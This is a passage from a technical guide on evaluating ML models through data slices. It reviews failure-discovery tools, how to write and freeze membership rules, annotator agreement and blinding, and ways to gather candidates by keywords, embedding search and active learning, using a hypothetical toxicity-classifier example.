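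Johnson and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses failed because the algorithms return the worst examples from a group on which the model does reasonably well overall, which fits how these algorithms choose examples. But a student may also have described the wrong feature of a cluster that did reflect a real weakness. This is a serious possibility because students so often disagreed. To tell which explanation is right, people would have to agree on the concept, find all its members, and compare the model's accuracy on those inside and outside the cluster.

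Testing each description is still worthwhile despite these objections, because a substantial share of plausible descriptions under all three approaches did not show a large gap on further examples.

### Letting people refine the description

One of the students wanted to retrieve other photographs while writing a hypothesis, to see how good it was. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that allows this. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision searches LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned images, and runs the model on the results. The user marks some of these images as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the earlier images, preferably failures, so it moves towards images that the model gets wrong. The user can change the description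 at any time.

Forty people with training in machine learning used AdaVision on image classification, object detection or captioning. They found nearly twice as many failures as with a version that searched by description alone. Because the tool is designed to search for failures, counting those found in a session would overestimate the failure rate.

Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions, covering six categories such as bananas and brooms, and 30 that Domino had generated for the same categories. For each description, they searched LAION-5B again using only the description and labelled the first 50 images that matched, excluding any that AdaVision users had already seen. The table shows how often two image classifiers named an object that was not in the picture. ViT-H/14 is the stronger of the two.

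| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Matching Domino's descriptions, written from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Matching Domino's descriptions, written by a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Matching AdaVision users' descriptions | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The weaknesses that users described also appeared on new images. ResNet-50 had them too, although the users had tested only ViT-H/14. When Gao and colleagues collected images for the same descriptions from Google, ViT-H/14 failed on 23% of them, so the weaknesses were not limited to LAION-5B.

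Gao and colleagues' judgement that Domino's failure rates are close to the baseline depends on which baseline is used. ViT-H/14 failed on 11.5% of the original ImageNet validation set, one of their two baselines, but under a looser definition of failure. The plain descriptions are a closer comparison because they use the same image collection, search and definition as Domino's. Images matching Domino's descriptions were about six times as likely to cause a failure in ViT-H/14 as images matching the plain ones, although the gap was only about 7 percentage points. Even the plain descriptions may understate the ordinary failure rate if CLIP favours clear views here too.

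One of Domino's descriptions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was clear, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new images that matched it. Gao and colleagues point out that a caption can describe a set of failures without including what caused them. Before testing, they excluded 62% of the descriptions written from templates and 33% of those from the captioning model because they made no sense or left out the object, as in "a photo of skiing at sandal".

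These results look worse for Domino than those of Johnson and colleagues, where most of its clusters led people to a gap of more than 20 points. But here machines wrote the descriptions, and Domino had less data. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per category, and ViT-H/14 typically got about six of them wrong in these categories. With so few errors divided among five clusters, the results depend heavily on chance.

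### A search that starts from errors

VISLIX (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for object detectors, also lets users test their own hypotheses. In an interview study with six experts who worked on driver assistance and autonomous driving, one noticed snow in some of the pictures and wondered whether it made a car detector worse. The expert searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider until the results looked right. In the resulting slice, the detector had missed 8 cars and produced 5 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real cars that it found, was 27%, compared with 78% over all the validation images. Its precision, the share of its detections that really were cars, was 38%, compared with 80%.

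The gap is very large, but the two percentages imply that the slice contained only three correct detections. There were so few because VISLIX compares the user's query with text explanations that it writes in advance, and it writes them only for errors. The query therefore can't find correct detections. VISLIX adds a correct detection afterwards only if its embedding is closer to one of the selected errors than those errors typically are to each other. A car that the detector found easily in a snowy street may have an embedding too far from the errors to qualify, even though it belongs in the slice.

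If the validation images contained 30 more correctly detected cars in snow, recall on the complete slice would be 33 out of 41, or 80%, and precision would be 87%. The detector would then be slightly better in snow than elsewhere. The VISLIX slice doesn't rule this out. The 13 errors do support the expert's more limited conclusion that a covering of snow or branches, in poor visibility, can affect the detector.

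The clusters can still guide repairs. Yan and colleagues gave a person detector extra training on images resembling eight slices that the experts had saved, and its overall score rose from 0.754 to about 0.785. The same amount of extra training on the original data lowered the score to 0.727. They plan to extend the search beyond the validation images, which would let users test a hypothesis on new examples. *HiBug2* (2025) goes beyond the validation set by predicting slices that might cause errors. These predictions are also hypotheses to test, made by replacing one tag in a known error slice with a similar tag or by prompting a language model for ideas.

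### Including the successes

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a hypothesis instead of a cluster. A language model lists conditions that might cause a detector to make errors, such as a bicycle at night, and adds others based on image captions. A second model, which can process images, then estimates the probability that each correct detection and each error meets a given condition. If the condition causes errors, the error rate should rise with that probability.

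This test can reject a hypothesis. It supported the suspected weakness on dumpsters that look like trucks, but rejected the one on very distant cars because the error rate showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide.

Zhang and colleagues ignore examples with a probability below 0.5 and test for a rising trend among the rest, which is not the same as testing for a performance gap. If a detector missed 60% of all bicycles behind people, however certain the second model was that a person was in the way, the trend would be flat and the test would reject a serious weakness. The test can also accept a false weakness by chance, because it uses the steepest slope in any stretch of the data, and a stretch may contain as few as five examples. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which worked about equally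 well.

In the main benchmark, 74% of the descriptions that the system produced matched weaknesses that experts had defined in advance. This is easier in the benchmark than in practice, because its creators replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the predefined groups. That left few errors that could support a false hypothesis.

Recent work on language models varies in how much it uses successes. *ProbeLLM* pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, and gives both to a language model that writes the description. This should keep the description from becoming too broad, but it doesn't measure how often the tested model fails across all the questions that fit the description. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses the mistakes of AI agents, tests its descriptions on failures it set aside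 before writing them. This shows whether a description fits new failures of the same kind, but not how often an agent succeeds under the same conditions, because the test contains no successes.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, come closest to testing a description on a complete slice. They divide a benchmark's questions into a tree of capabilities according to what each question requires, without using the model's scores. They then find the branches where the model does badly and use their descriptions as hypotheses. To check a description, they take a separate set of questions from the same source, have a language model pick out every question that tests the described capability, and calculate the evaluated model's accuracy on all of them.

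This avoids several of the problems in the photograph studies, because the test questions played no part in forming the hypothesis and no ranking could favour easy or difficult members. On benchmarks of mathematics problems and chatbot conversations, Zeng and colleagues report that their method identified weaknesses more precisely than earlier methods. The test still depends on which questions the language model chooses. One of their descriptions, "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", leaves it unclear whether a problem counts if it can also be solved without trigonometry.

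## Writing the rule for what belongs

Whoever writes the membership rule has to decide whether a geometry problem counts as trigonometry when a student could solve it another way. Until they do, nobody can say whether the trigonometry slice is complete. The concept "related to Muslims" leaves many more such questions open, and most of them come up only when people start reading comments.

A team can write the rule in seven steps:

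1. Fix the pool, so that nobody adds or drops examples later.
2. Write the criterion in a sentence or two, with the purpose of the slice.
3. Have at least two people separately label a small, varied sample.
4. Collect the examples on which they disagreed or hesitated.
5. Decide each kind of doubtful case, and write the decision into the rule with an example.
6. Relabel the sample, then try the rule on fresh examples. Repeat until new kinds of dispute become rare.
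7. Freeze the rule before anyone sees the model's score on the slice.

A random sample of 100 comments from the hypothetical pool of 10,000 would contain only about three that discuss Muslims. A better sample mixes comments that name Muslims with comments on related subjects, such as immigration and other religions, and a few random ones.

Some of the disputes will be plain mistakes, which need a corrected label but no new decision. In a legal search exercise in 2009, law students and contract lawyers judged about 49,000 documents. Senior lawyers overturned 89% of the nearly 3,000 judgements that the participating teams appealed. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, reread a sample of the overturned judgements and found only about 5% arguable. One reviewer had rejected an email in which someone planned to be "shredding" all morning, although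 the request was for messages about destroying documents. An email that joked about watching Monday night football was harder to classify, because the request covered football but the email mentioned it only in passing.

The 5% is probably too low for disputes in general. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (Webber, Chandar and Carterette, 2012) points out that the teams appealed only where they thought the mistake was beyond argument.

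### Mention, topic and implication

A comment can mention Muslims by using a word such as "Muslim" or "Islam", have them as its topic with or without naming them, or refer to them by implication, so that a reader needs outside knowledge to see the connection. Yang and colleagues reproduce one comment that mentions a Muslim woman jailed for an attack with a golf club. Another calls for a ban on immigrants with religious ties to Saudi Arabia, which is clearly meant to keep out Muslims, though the comment contains no word for them.

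Suppose a team sorts the possible members of the hypothetical pool into six kinds. The first three contain the 300 members counted so far, and the other three cover the 100 comments that a broader rule would add.

| Kind of comment | Comments | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Muslims or Islam as its topic | 180 | 153 | 85% |
| Names them in passing | 80 | 73 | 91% |
| Means them without naming them | 40 | 38 | 95% |
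| Discusses Saudi Arabia or another mainly Muslim country, but not religion | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Refers to a mosque only as a place | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Names a person whose surname is common among Muslims | 20 | 19 | 95% |

If the rule requires Muslims to be the named topic, the slice has 180 comments and the classifier is 85% accurate on it, 5 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole pool. If the rule accepts any mention, the slice has 260 comments and the gap is 3 points. Adding implied references brings the slice to 300 comments and the gap to 2 points. Including all six kinds brings it to 400 comments and eliminates the gap, although the classifier hasn't changed.

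The choice also affects what the score measures. If the slice includes comments about Saudi oil prices, its score partly reflects how the classifier handles talk about foreign governments. A team that cares about hostility towards Muslims could include comments about a country only if they connect its people or policies with Islam.

Complaints about parking near a mosque can help test whether the word "mosque" causes false alarms, but they provide little evidence about the treatment of Muslims. But a comment that opposes a new mosque because of who would pray there belongs with the implied references. Surnames have the weakest case for inclusion, because the labeller would be guessing at a stranger's religion. It is reasonable to test whether the classifier reacts to names, but that test needs its own criterion.

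Labellers should record what kind of comment each one is, as well as whether it belongs in the slice. If the team later changes its mind about including comments about mosques, it can then recalculate the slice without rereading the pool.

Precise wording can settle whether a text belongs. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) had three language models label texts under competing definitions of the same concept. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under one definition and rejected it under another, citing that definition's minimum of 50 people.

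### Hiding the model's errors from the labellers

The 100 doubtful comments show why labellers must not know which examples the classifier got wrong. It is right on 96 of them and wrong on four. Labellers who suspect it of bias might include only the four errors, which would give an accuracy of 264 out of 304, or 86.8%. Labellers who want it to look good might include only the 96 successes, which would give 360 out of 396, or 90.9%. They could defend each decision individually and might not notice that they were favouring one result.

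Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare reviewers who can guess how others have coded a document to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. They argue that nobody can put a limit on the error this knowledge introduces. Labellers should see the model's successes and failures together, in random order, with its predictions hidden. A batch made up entirely of the model's mistakes, or a list sorted by its confidence, can still give them clues about the hidden predictions.

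The rule, like the individual labels, needs to be protected from the influence of the scores, so the team freezes it before scoring. Someone who had seen the scores for the six kinds of comment could choose a rule that produced a gap of 5 points or one that produced no gap. The developer who first noticed the false alarms can still propose the rule, but other people should decide the doubtful cases.

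### Criteria that shift as people read

The freeze comes last because people rarely know exactly what they want until they have seen examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's answers. The model had to pick out well-known entities, such as people and companies, from tweets, and the practitioners graded its answers as good or bad. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers. Practitioners also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had rejected any answer that included anything but proper nouns, but after reading more answers they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

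Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They doubt that longer sessions would end it, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw. The study was small, with sessions of up to 40 minutes, and "a good answer" is vaguer than most slicing criteria. But in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 practitioners refining a language model's scores for material such as essays and résumés also discovered their criteria bit by bit. One participant in the SemSlicer study also changed the criterion from "gender" to "power imbalance".

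The practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun criterion did so to fit what the model produced. Labellers who see the comments but not the classifier's verdicts can't make that adjustment. They will still find unexpected kinds of comment, so they need to read a fair number before the rule is final. One of the practitioners thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

If the rule changes after labelling has begun, the team doesn't have to start again. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the records that a revised definition could affect, automatically relabelling those that are clear under the new definition, and sending only the ambiguous ones to people.

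People's judgements also vary under a fixed rule. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. The first annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the second gave 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on another day.

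Because the items came in random order, such a shift affects all groups about equally, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts the absolute rates. Similarly, if labellers become stricter halfway through a shuffled pool, the slice will be too small, but it shouldn't lose more of the model's successes than of its failures.

Shuffling doesn't help when batches arrive months apart, as production logs do. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares two waves of ratings of research ideas and uses control ideas to separate changes in the ideas from changes in the raters. A team monitoring a slice could do something similar by mixing some of March's comments into April's batch.

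### How far judges agree

Percentage agreement is misleading when members are rare. Suppose one judge finds 300 comments about Muslims in the pool of 10,000, another finds 320, and 240 are on both lists. The judges gave the same label to 9,860 comments, or 98.6%, but most of those are obviously not about Muslims.

*Overlap*, also called the Jaccard index, leaves out the examples that both judges rejected. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of examples that the two judges accepted,

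$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{240}{300+320-240}=63\%$$

The numerator is the number of examples that both judges accepted, and the denominator is the number that at least one accepted. If the first judge is the standard, the second judge has a slice recall of 80% (240 of 300) and a slice precision of 75% (240 of 320).

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from research on search engines, where people judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared the judgements of people who had written search topics with those of two other assessors for each topic, and found overlaps of 42% and 49%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper bound for a search system, since people agree only to that extent.

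Webber and colleagues showed that even these overlaps were too high as estimates for the full set of documents. The other assessors had reread 91% of the documents that the topic's author accepted but only 14% of those the author rejected, so they had little chance to accept documents the author had rejected. Corrected for this, the overlaps were about 30% and 35%. Checking agreement only on comments already in a slice will overestimate it in the same way, so the check also needs examples from the excluded pool.

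A single expert is more consistent, but still far from perfect. Roger Christman, a state archivist in Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again for *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), without seeing his earlier decisions. The estimated overlap between the two reviews was 81% for emails under a legal hold connected with the Virginia Tech shooting, 64% for restricted records and 60% for emails that counted as archival records at all. If two reviews accept the same number of emails, a 60% overlap means that each contains 75% of what the other accepted.

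Longer instructions may not help much. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, describes an experiment in which two high school students judged documents from the legal search exercise, first with a one-sentence request and then with five pages of guidelines and examples. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.52 with the short request and 0.53 with the guidelines. After they reviewed the documents together, it rose to at least 0.95, but neither student's agreement with the official judgements exceeded 0.69. High agreement between labellers therefore doesn't show that they are applying the criterion as the person who set it would.

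The experiment covered only one topic and two students, and other work has been more encouraging. In *LazyReview* (2025), annotators classified careless reasoning in peer reviews. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.31 to 0.52 over three rounds as the researchers revised the guidelines and added worked examples. Some of that increase may have come from the annotators' growing practice.

Because judges differ, slice recall always depends on whose labels define the members. Cormack and Grossman (2026) make this point in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, using documents from the opioid industry. In the legal search exercise, the estimated recall of the best searches for four topics rose from under 20% to about 80% after the senior lawyers corrected the first reviewers' labels, although the searches themselves had not changed. Anyone who claims 95% slice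 recall therefore needs to say whose judgement they measured it against. If that person would reproduce only 75% of the same slice on a second reading, the same labels were probably used both to build the slice and to check it.

Comparisons between systems are less sensitive to the choice of judge. When Voorhees switched judges, the ranking of search systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.90 for newer systems, although some of them changed rank. But each ranking averaged results over more than 40 topics, and a slice has only one criterion, so its results could be less stable.

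### When judges still differ

A team can give one expert the final word. In American lawsuits, a senior lawyer certifies to the court that a search was adequate, and Webber notes that a reviewer who disagrees with that lawyer has, by definition, made an error. For a slice, the natural choice is the person who will act on the score. Having one expert decide gives labellers quick answers and makes someone responsible for them. The expert should write the decisions down, though, because memory is unreliable. Grossman was the senior lawyer for one topic in the 2009 exercise and later reconsidered ten disputed documents without seeing the earlier rulings. Only five of the new rulings clearly matched the old ones.

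Majority votes are better at removing careless mistakes. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert achieves about 65% recall and precision against another expert's judgements, and that a majority of three might achieve 75%. In the example above, a second judge would have to read all 10,000 comments, and a third would read the 140 on which the first two disagreed. But a vote can't resolve a disagreement about meaning. If two of the three judges think that comments on Saudi oil prices count, those comments enter the slice even though nobody has decided whether the rule should include them.

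A "borderline" class keeps doubtful examples visible instead of forcing a yes or no. Scales with more grades are harder to apply consistently. In the study by Parry and colleagues, agreement between judges, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was between 0.17 and 0.28 on four grades of relevance, and between 0.31 and 0.44 after they merged the grades into two. One borderline class, with a written list of the cases that go in it, is probably enough for most slices.

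The team can also score the model under both a strict and a broad rule. In the hypothetical pool, whether there is a gap depends on the 100 doubtful comments. If the classifier had scored 70% under both rules, the team would have had little reason to argue about those comments.

Every example that fits the strict rule should also fit the broad one, but labelling separately for each rule may produce contradictions. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* compared a definition of assassination that includes failed attempts with one that requires the target to die. Models labelled some texts as assassinations under the stricter definition, but gave only 90% to 96% of those texts the same label under the looser one, depending on the model. Labelling each comment once, by kind, avoids this problem because the team can build both slices from the same labels.

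## Gathering candidates with metadata, keywords, search and human feedback

Once the team has frozen the membership rule, it has to find the examples the rule covers. Reading all 10,000 comments in the hypothetical pool would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each, and nobody could read a month of production logs that way. Teams therefore use a faster method to pick out likely members and apply the rule only to those. The slice will lack any members that this method misses.

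### Labels that already exist

The easiest way to gather candidates is to reuse a label that someone has already recorded. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform where developers publish model evaluations and can define slices. They found 17 slicing criteria, which the projects had used 282 times.

| How developers made the slice | Criteria | Uses | Examples |
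|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labels | 5 | 124 | Subject area, language |
| Simple calculation | 6 | 109 | Length of the text, number of answer choices |
| Pattern matching | 5 | 46 | "What" or "how" questions, programs that use a given library |
| Machine learning | 1 | 3 | Topic |

All but three of the uses relied on an existing label or a few lines of code. But many of the weaknesses researchers suspect would be hard to turn into slices with code. This is true of 32 of the 41 behavioural tests for language models that Yang and colleagues cite, and of four of the eight suspected weaknesses they cite in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The survey can't show which slices developers wanted and gave up on, but developers probably tend to build the easy ones.

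An existing label misses members of a slice when the people who assigned it were following a different rule. Online shops file each product under a category, and Yang and colleagues warn that categories such as clothes and sports overlap. A review of running shorts filed under sports belongs in a slice about clothing, but selecting by the clothing label will miss it. The team can spot such omissions by reading a few dozen reviews from neighbouring categories.

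Labels are more dependable for narrowing the pool than for defining the slice. For *INQUIRE*, Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) needed every photograph of a black skimmer, a seabird, skimming the water for food. The photographs had no label for skimming, but volunteers had recorded the species of every animal. Filtering by species reduced a collection of nearly five million photographs to at most 550, few enough for a person to check. For flamingos standing on one leg, the filter had to include four species. The filter can let in non-members, because a person will remove them, but it must include every relevant species.

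### Keywords

A keyword search returns every text that contains a given string. Yang and colleagues searched 196 hotel reviews for those about the hotel's location. The keyword "location" found about 2 of the 34 reviews in that slice, a slice recall of 5.9%. Reviewers who like a hotel's location often don't use the word, and write instead that the beach is ten minutes away.

They then wrote a longer pattern that also matched "walk", "far from", "close to", "neighborhood" and "near". Slice recall rose to 65%, or about 22 members. But they wrote the pattern after inspecting 30% of the true members, about ten reviews, and they acknowledge that this overfitted it. If the pattern matched all ten, it matched only 12 of the other 24, so its recall on new reviews might be nearer 50%. A team without a complete slice couldn't have inspected 30% of the members before writing a pattern.

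Adding words to a pattern also makes it match more non-members. For example, the longer pattern matches "nearly" and "far from clean". Yang and colleagues report only the recall of their two patterns, so the loss in precision is unknown.

Keywords work much better when people usually name the concept. In the hypothetical pool, 260 of the 300 members name Muslims or Islam, so a search for the two words could have a slice recall of 87%. The other 40 refer to Muslims only by implication. In this invented example, the classifier is 95% accurate on those 40 and 87% on the 260. If a classifier overreacts to the word "Muslim", a search for that word will find the comments it tends to misclassify and miss many that it classifies correctly, so the slice will make the classifier look worse than it is.

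To check how much a keyword search misses, the team can collect some members of the slice another way and count how many contain a keyword. If a colleague finds 20 members by browsing old discussions about immigration, and only 12 contain either keyword, the search is probably missing a lot. This works only if the colleague didn't find them by looking for the same keywords.

### Ranking the pool by similarity

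Similarity search doesn't need the right words. A model turns each example in the pool into an embedding and stores it, then turns a description such as "comments about Muslims" into an embedding of the same kind. The search compares the description's embedding $q$ with each example's embedding $x$ by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(q,x)=\frac{q\cdot x}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

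The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The search sorts the pool from most to least similar, and the team reads down the list to some cutoff. Embedding the pool is slow, but the team does it only once, and after that searching with a new description takes milliseconds.

The choice of cutoff trades recall against precision. A search of the hypothetical pool might give these results:

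| Examples read | Members among them | Slice recall | Precision before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 32% | 95% |
| 300 | 210 | 70% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 270 | 90% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 294 | 98% | 10% |

Nearly all of the first 100 results belong in the slice, but two thirds of its members are further down. A team can't tell this from the similarity scores. A score that indicates a sure match for one description may indicate a poor match for another, so the team can't use one cutoff for every slice.

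The first results of an embedding search are mostly typical members of the slice. An embedding represents everything about an example in one list of numbers, so it mostly reflects the main subject. A search for "comments about Muslims" will therefore rank a comment that discusses Islam throughout above a long complaint about taxes that mentions a Muslim neighbour in its last line. Johnson and colleagues found in their photograph searches that the top-ranked examples can also be unusually easy for the model under test.

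Some criteria are hard for similarity search even when the members are typical. One reason is negation. The embedding of "European Stag Beetle lacking mandibles", a description in INQUIRE, may well be closest to pictures of beetles with large mandibles, because the description contains the word "mandibles". Relations are also hard, because a picture of a grebe with chicks on its back contains the same animals as one of a grebe swimming beside its chicks. Other criteria depend on knowledge that isn't in the description. Axanthism, for example, is a mutation that can turn a green frog blue. A model that hasn't learned the word may rank ordinary green frogs above blue ones, which is worse than random order.

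### INQUIRE: 250 searches with known answers

Researchers can measure what a search misses only if they already know every match in the pool. *INQUIRE* provides such a pool of photographs. Vendrow and colleagues collected 250 descriptions from the scientific literature and from interviews with ecologists and other experts, then used them to search 4.8 million pictures from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of wildlife. Annotators checked 194,334 pictures and accepted 32,696 as matches. Half of the descriptions had 46 matches or fewer, and the most for any description was about 1,500.

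For most descriptions, the annotators used species filters. For 12 that had no obvious species, such as pictures containing a measuring scale and a colour swatch, they read down a CLIP ranking until at least 100 results in a row did not match. Any matches further down would be wrongly counted as non-matches. Vendrow and colleagues argue that this is not a serious problem, because missed matches would unfairly favour the CLIP model that produced the ranking, and a different model scored about as well. That is weak evidence, since an advantage of 20 points on all 12 descriptions would raise the CLIP model's overall average by only one point. The instructions also let annotators stop early if they saw barely any matches in a batch of 200, so some of the filtered searches may be incomplete too.

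A larger limitation is that Vendrow and colleagues dropped any description whose matches they couldn't label comprehensively. That was necessary for a benchmark, but it means most of the remaining criteria have a convenient filter, unlike "comments about Muslims".

*INQUIRE* scores each ranking by average precision over the first 50 results:

$$\mathrm{AP@50}=\frac{1}{\min(50,R)}\sum_{i=1}^{50}P(i)\,\mathrm{rel}(i)$$

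Here $R$ is the number of members in the pool, $\mathrm{rel}(i)$ is 1 if the $i$-th result is a member and 0 if not, and $P(i)$ is the share of members among the first $i$ results. The table shows averages over the 200 descriptions in the test set, multiplied by 100.

| Method | AP@50 |
|---|---|
| A small CLIP model (ViT-B-32) | 7.5 |
| A large CLIP model (ViT-H-14) | 33.3 |
| The best embedding model (SigLIP SO400m) | 34.2 |
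| The large CLIP model's first 100 results, reordered by GPT-4o | 43.7 |
| The same 100 results in the best possible order | 65.6 |

The last row is the most useful for someone building a slice. The best possible order puts all the members first, so $P(i)$ is 1 for each of them. The score is then the number of members among the 100 results, capped at 50, divided by $\min(50,R)$. This equals the slice recall of the first 100 results if a description has 50 members or fewer, and is at least as high as that recall if it has more. So a person who read the first 100 results and judged every one correctly would find less than two thirds of the members, on average.

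A search can also have a high AP@50 but very low slice recall. If 1,500 examples match a description, a search that ranks 50 of them first gets a perfect AP@50, even though those 50 are only 3% of the slice.

The same models' scores have changed only slightly since publication. The benchmark's website, INQUIRE's *A Benchmark for Natural World Image Retrieval*, lists 47.1 for the combination with GPT-4o and 35.6 for the best embedding model. Cai (2026), in *When Vision Meets Texts in Listwise Reranking*, trained a much smaller model to reorder the 100 candidates. It scored 73.9 on nDCG, another measure of how near the top the members are, compared with 78.9 for GPT-4o and 52.6 for a random order. This test was easier than it sounds. *VisRet* (2025) found that many of the non-members among the candidates were obviously wrong, and kept only 59 of the 160 test descriptions for a harder version.

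The language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably judge the candidates better. Embedding models have also improved. In *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026), an embedding model picked the right picture from 25 similar ones for 80.4% of descriptions, about the same as GPT-4.1's 78.9%. But finding one match is much easier than finding them all. *SieveVL* (2026) tested a large reordering model on questions with about 265 candidate photographs each. The first ten results included at least one match for 70% of the questions, but only 20% of all the matches on average. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable for any question with more than ten matches.

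A better judge also cannot recover members that the first search left out. *TRIAD* (2026), which tests searches involving relations and combined conditions, reordered the first 30 results and reached between 41% and 77% of the score that a perfect order would have earned. A better judge could close that gap, but finding members below the first 30 requires a better or different first search.

### Several searches instead of one

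An easy way to improve on the first search is to add a search for each kind of member in the membership rule, using descriptions such as "the Turkish government and religion" or "banning immigrants from Saudi Arabia". A comment that is far from "comments about Muslims" may be close to one of these.

Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, compared this approach with reading down a single list. They used a standard collection of web passages with known relevant answers, and had GPT-4o-mini judge passages one at a time. Each method was limited to as many judgements as the query had known relevant passages. In the best method, GPT-5 wrote several versions of the query at the start, and a rule called *move-to-front* determined which list to read from next. Under this rule, GPT-4o-mini judges the next unread passage from the current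 list. If the passage is relevant, that list moves to the front of the queue. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini goes on to the next list.

In a second test, each method continued until it had found a set number of irrelevant passages in a row. Move-to-front with several queries found more relevant passages than any other method with all four search engines that Huo and colleagues tried, and reading down a single list was the least efficient. Move-to-front with several queries also required more judgements before stopping, because whenever one list stopped yielding relevant passages, another would supply one and restart the count. Recall in this test was relative to the passages that any of the methods had found, so it ignores passages that they all missed.

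The choice of search engine mattered about as much as how the lists were read. In the first test, the best combination clearly beat every method that used only BM25, a traditional formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

Comparing the lists also shows what the original search missed. If the search about Turkey finds 12 members and only two of them were among the first 1,000 results for "comments about Muslims", the original search is bad at finding that kind of member.

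### Learning from each judgement

So far, the person's decisions about individual examples haven't affected the ranking. *Continuous active learning* uses them to improve it:

1. Find a few members and non-members by searching, and label them.
2. Train a classifier on all the labels so far to predict which examples are members.
3. Score every unlabelled example in the pool.
4. Show the person the examples that are most likely to be members.
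5. Add the person's decisions to the labels and go back to step 2.

This classifier predicts whether an example belongs to the slice, and is separate from the toxicity classifier under test. As before, the person labels examples without seeing the toxicity classifier's predictions.

Suppose the person accepts a comment about Turkey's ruling party because it connects the party's policies with Islam. The membership classifier learns that words such as "AKP" predict membership, and similar comments move up the list. After a while the list contains fewer and fewer members. Deciding when it is safe to stop is a separate statistical problem, and a run of non-members does not prove that none are left.

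The person judges every example that enters the slice, so the slice's precision depends on the person, not the classifier. The amount of reading depends mainly on the number of members, because the person must read all of them plus some near misses. In the hypothetical pool, that might mean reading 600 comments instead of 10,000. Adding another 100,000 comments about gardening would hardly change that number.

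The method is weakest on members that look nothing like the ones found so far. If every early example names Islam, the classifier may give a low score to a comment about banning immigrants from certain countries. The team then stops finding new members while a whole group is still in the excluded pool. To guard against this, a team can start with at least one example of each kind in the rule and run a few new searches after the list seems exhausted. If those searches find members of a kind the classifier had ranked low, the team should add them to the labels and continue.

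### Choosing the most uncertain examples

Most research on active learning instead aims to train an accurate classifier with as few labels as possible. A common method is *uncertainty sampling*, which shows the person the examples whose predicted label is least certain. Suppose the membership classifier gives 50 comments a 95% chance of being members and another 50 a 50% chance. Continuous active learning shows the person the first group, which should contain about 47 members, while uncertainty sampling shows the second, which should contain about 25 but gives the classifier more information about where the boundary lies. Afterwards the classifier labels the remaining examples, so its mistakes go into the slice.

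Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. The system had to learn to recognise slices that the dataset's labels already defined, rather than discover new ones as the title suggests. Some slices were defined by the group a comment mentions and others by how readers reacted to it. Llama 3.1, a language model, turned each comment into numbers, and a small classifier learned from the labels which comments belonged to a slice. They compared three kinds of uncertainty sampling with three methods that select varied examples and with random choice. Uncertainty sampling gave the highest accuracy for a given number of labels.

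The best accuracy for "disagree", one of the slices based on reactions, was 85.8%, with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. The table shows the best result for each combination of features and classifier. The sparse features come from an autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the language model's internal activity into simpler parts.

| Features | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
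| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Embedding | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
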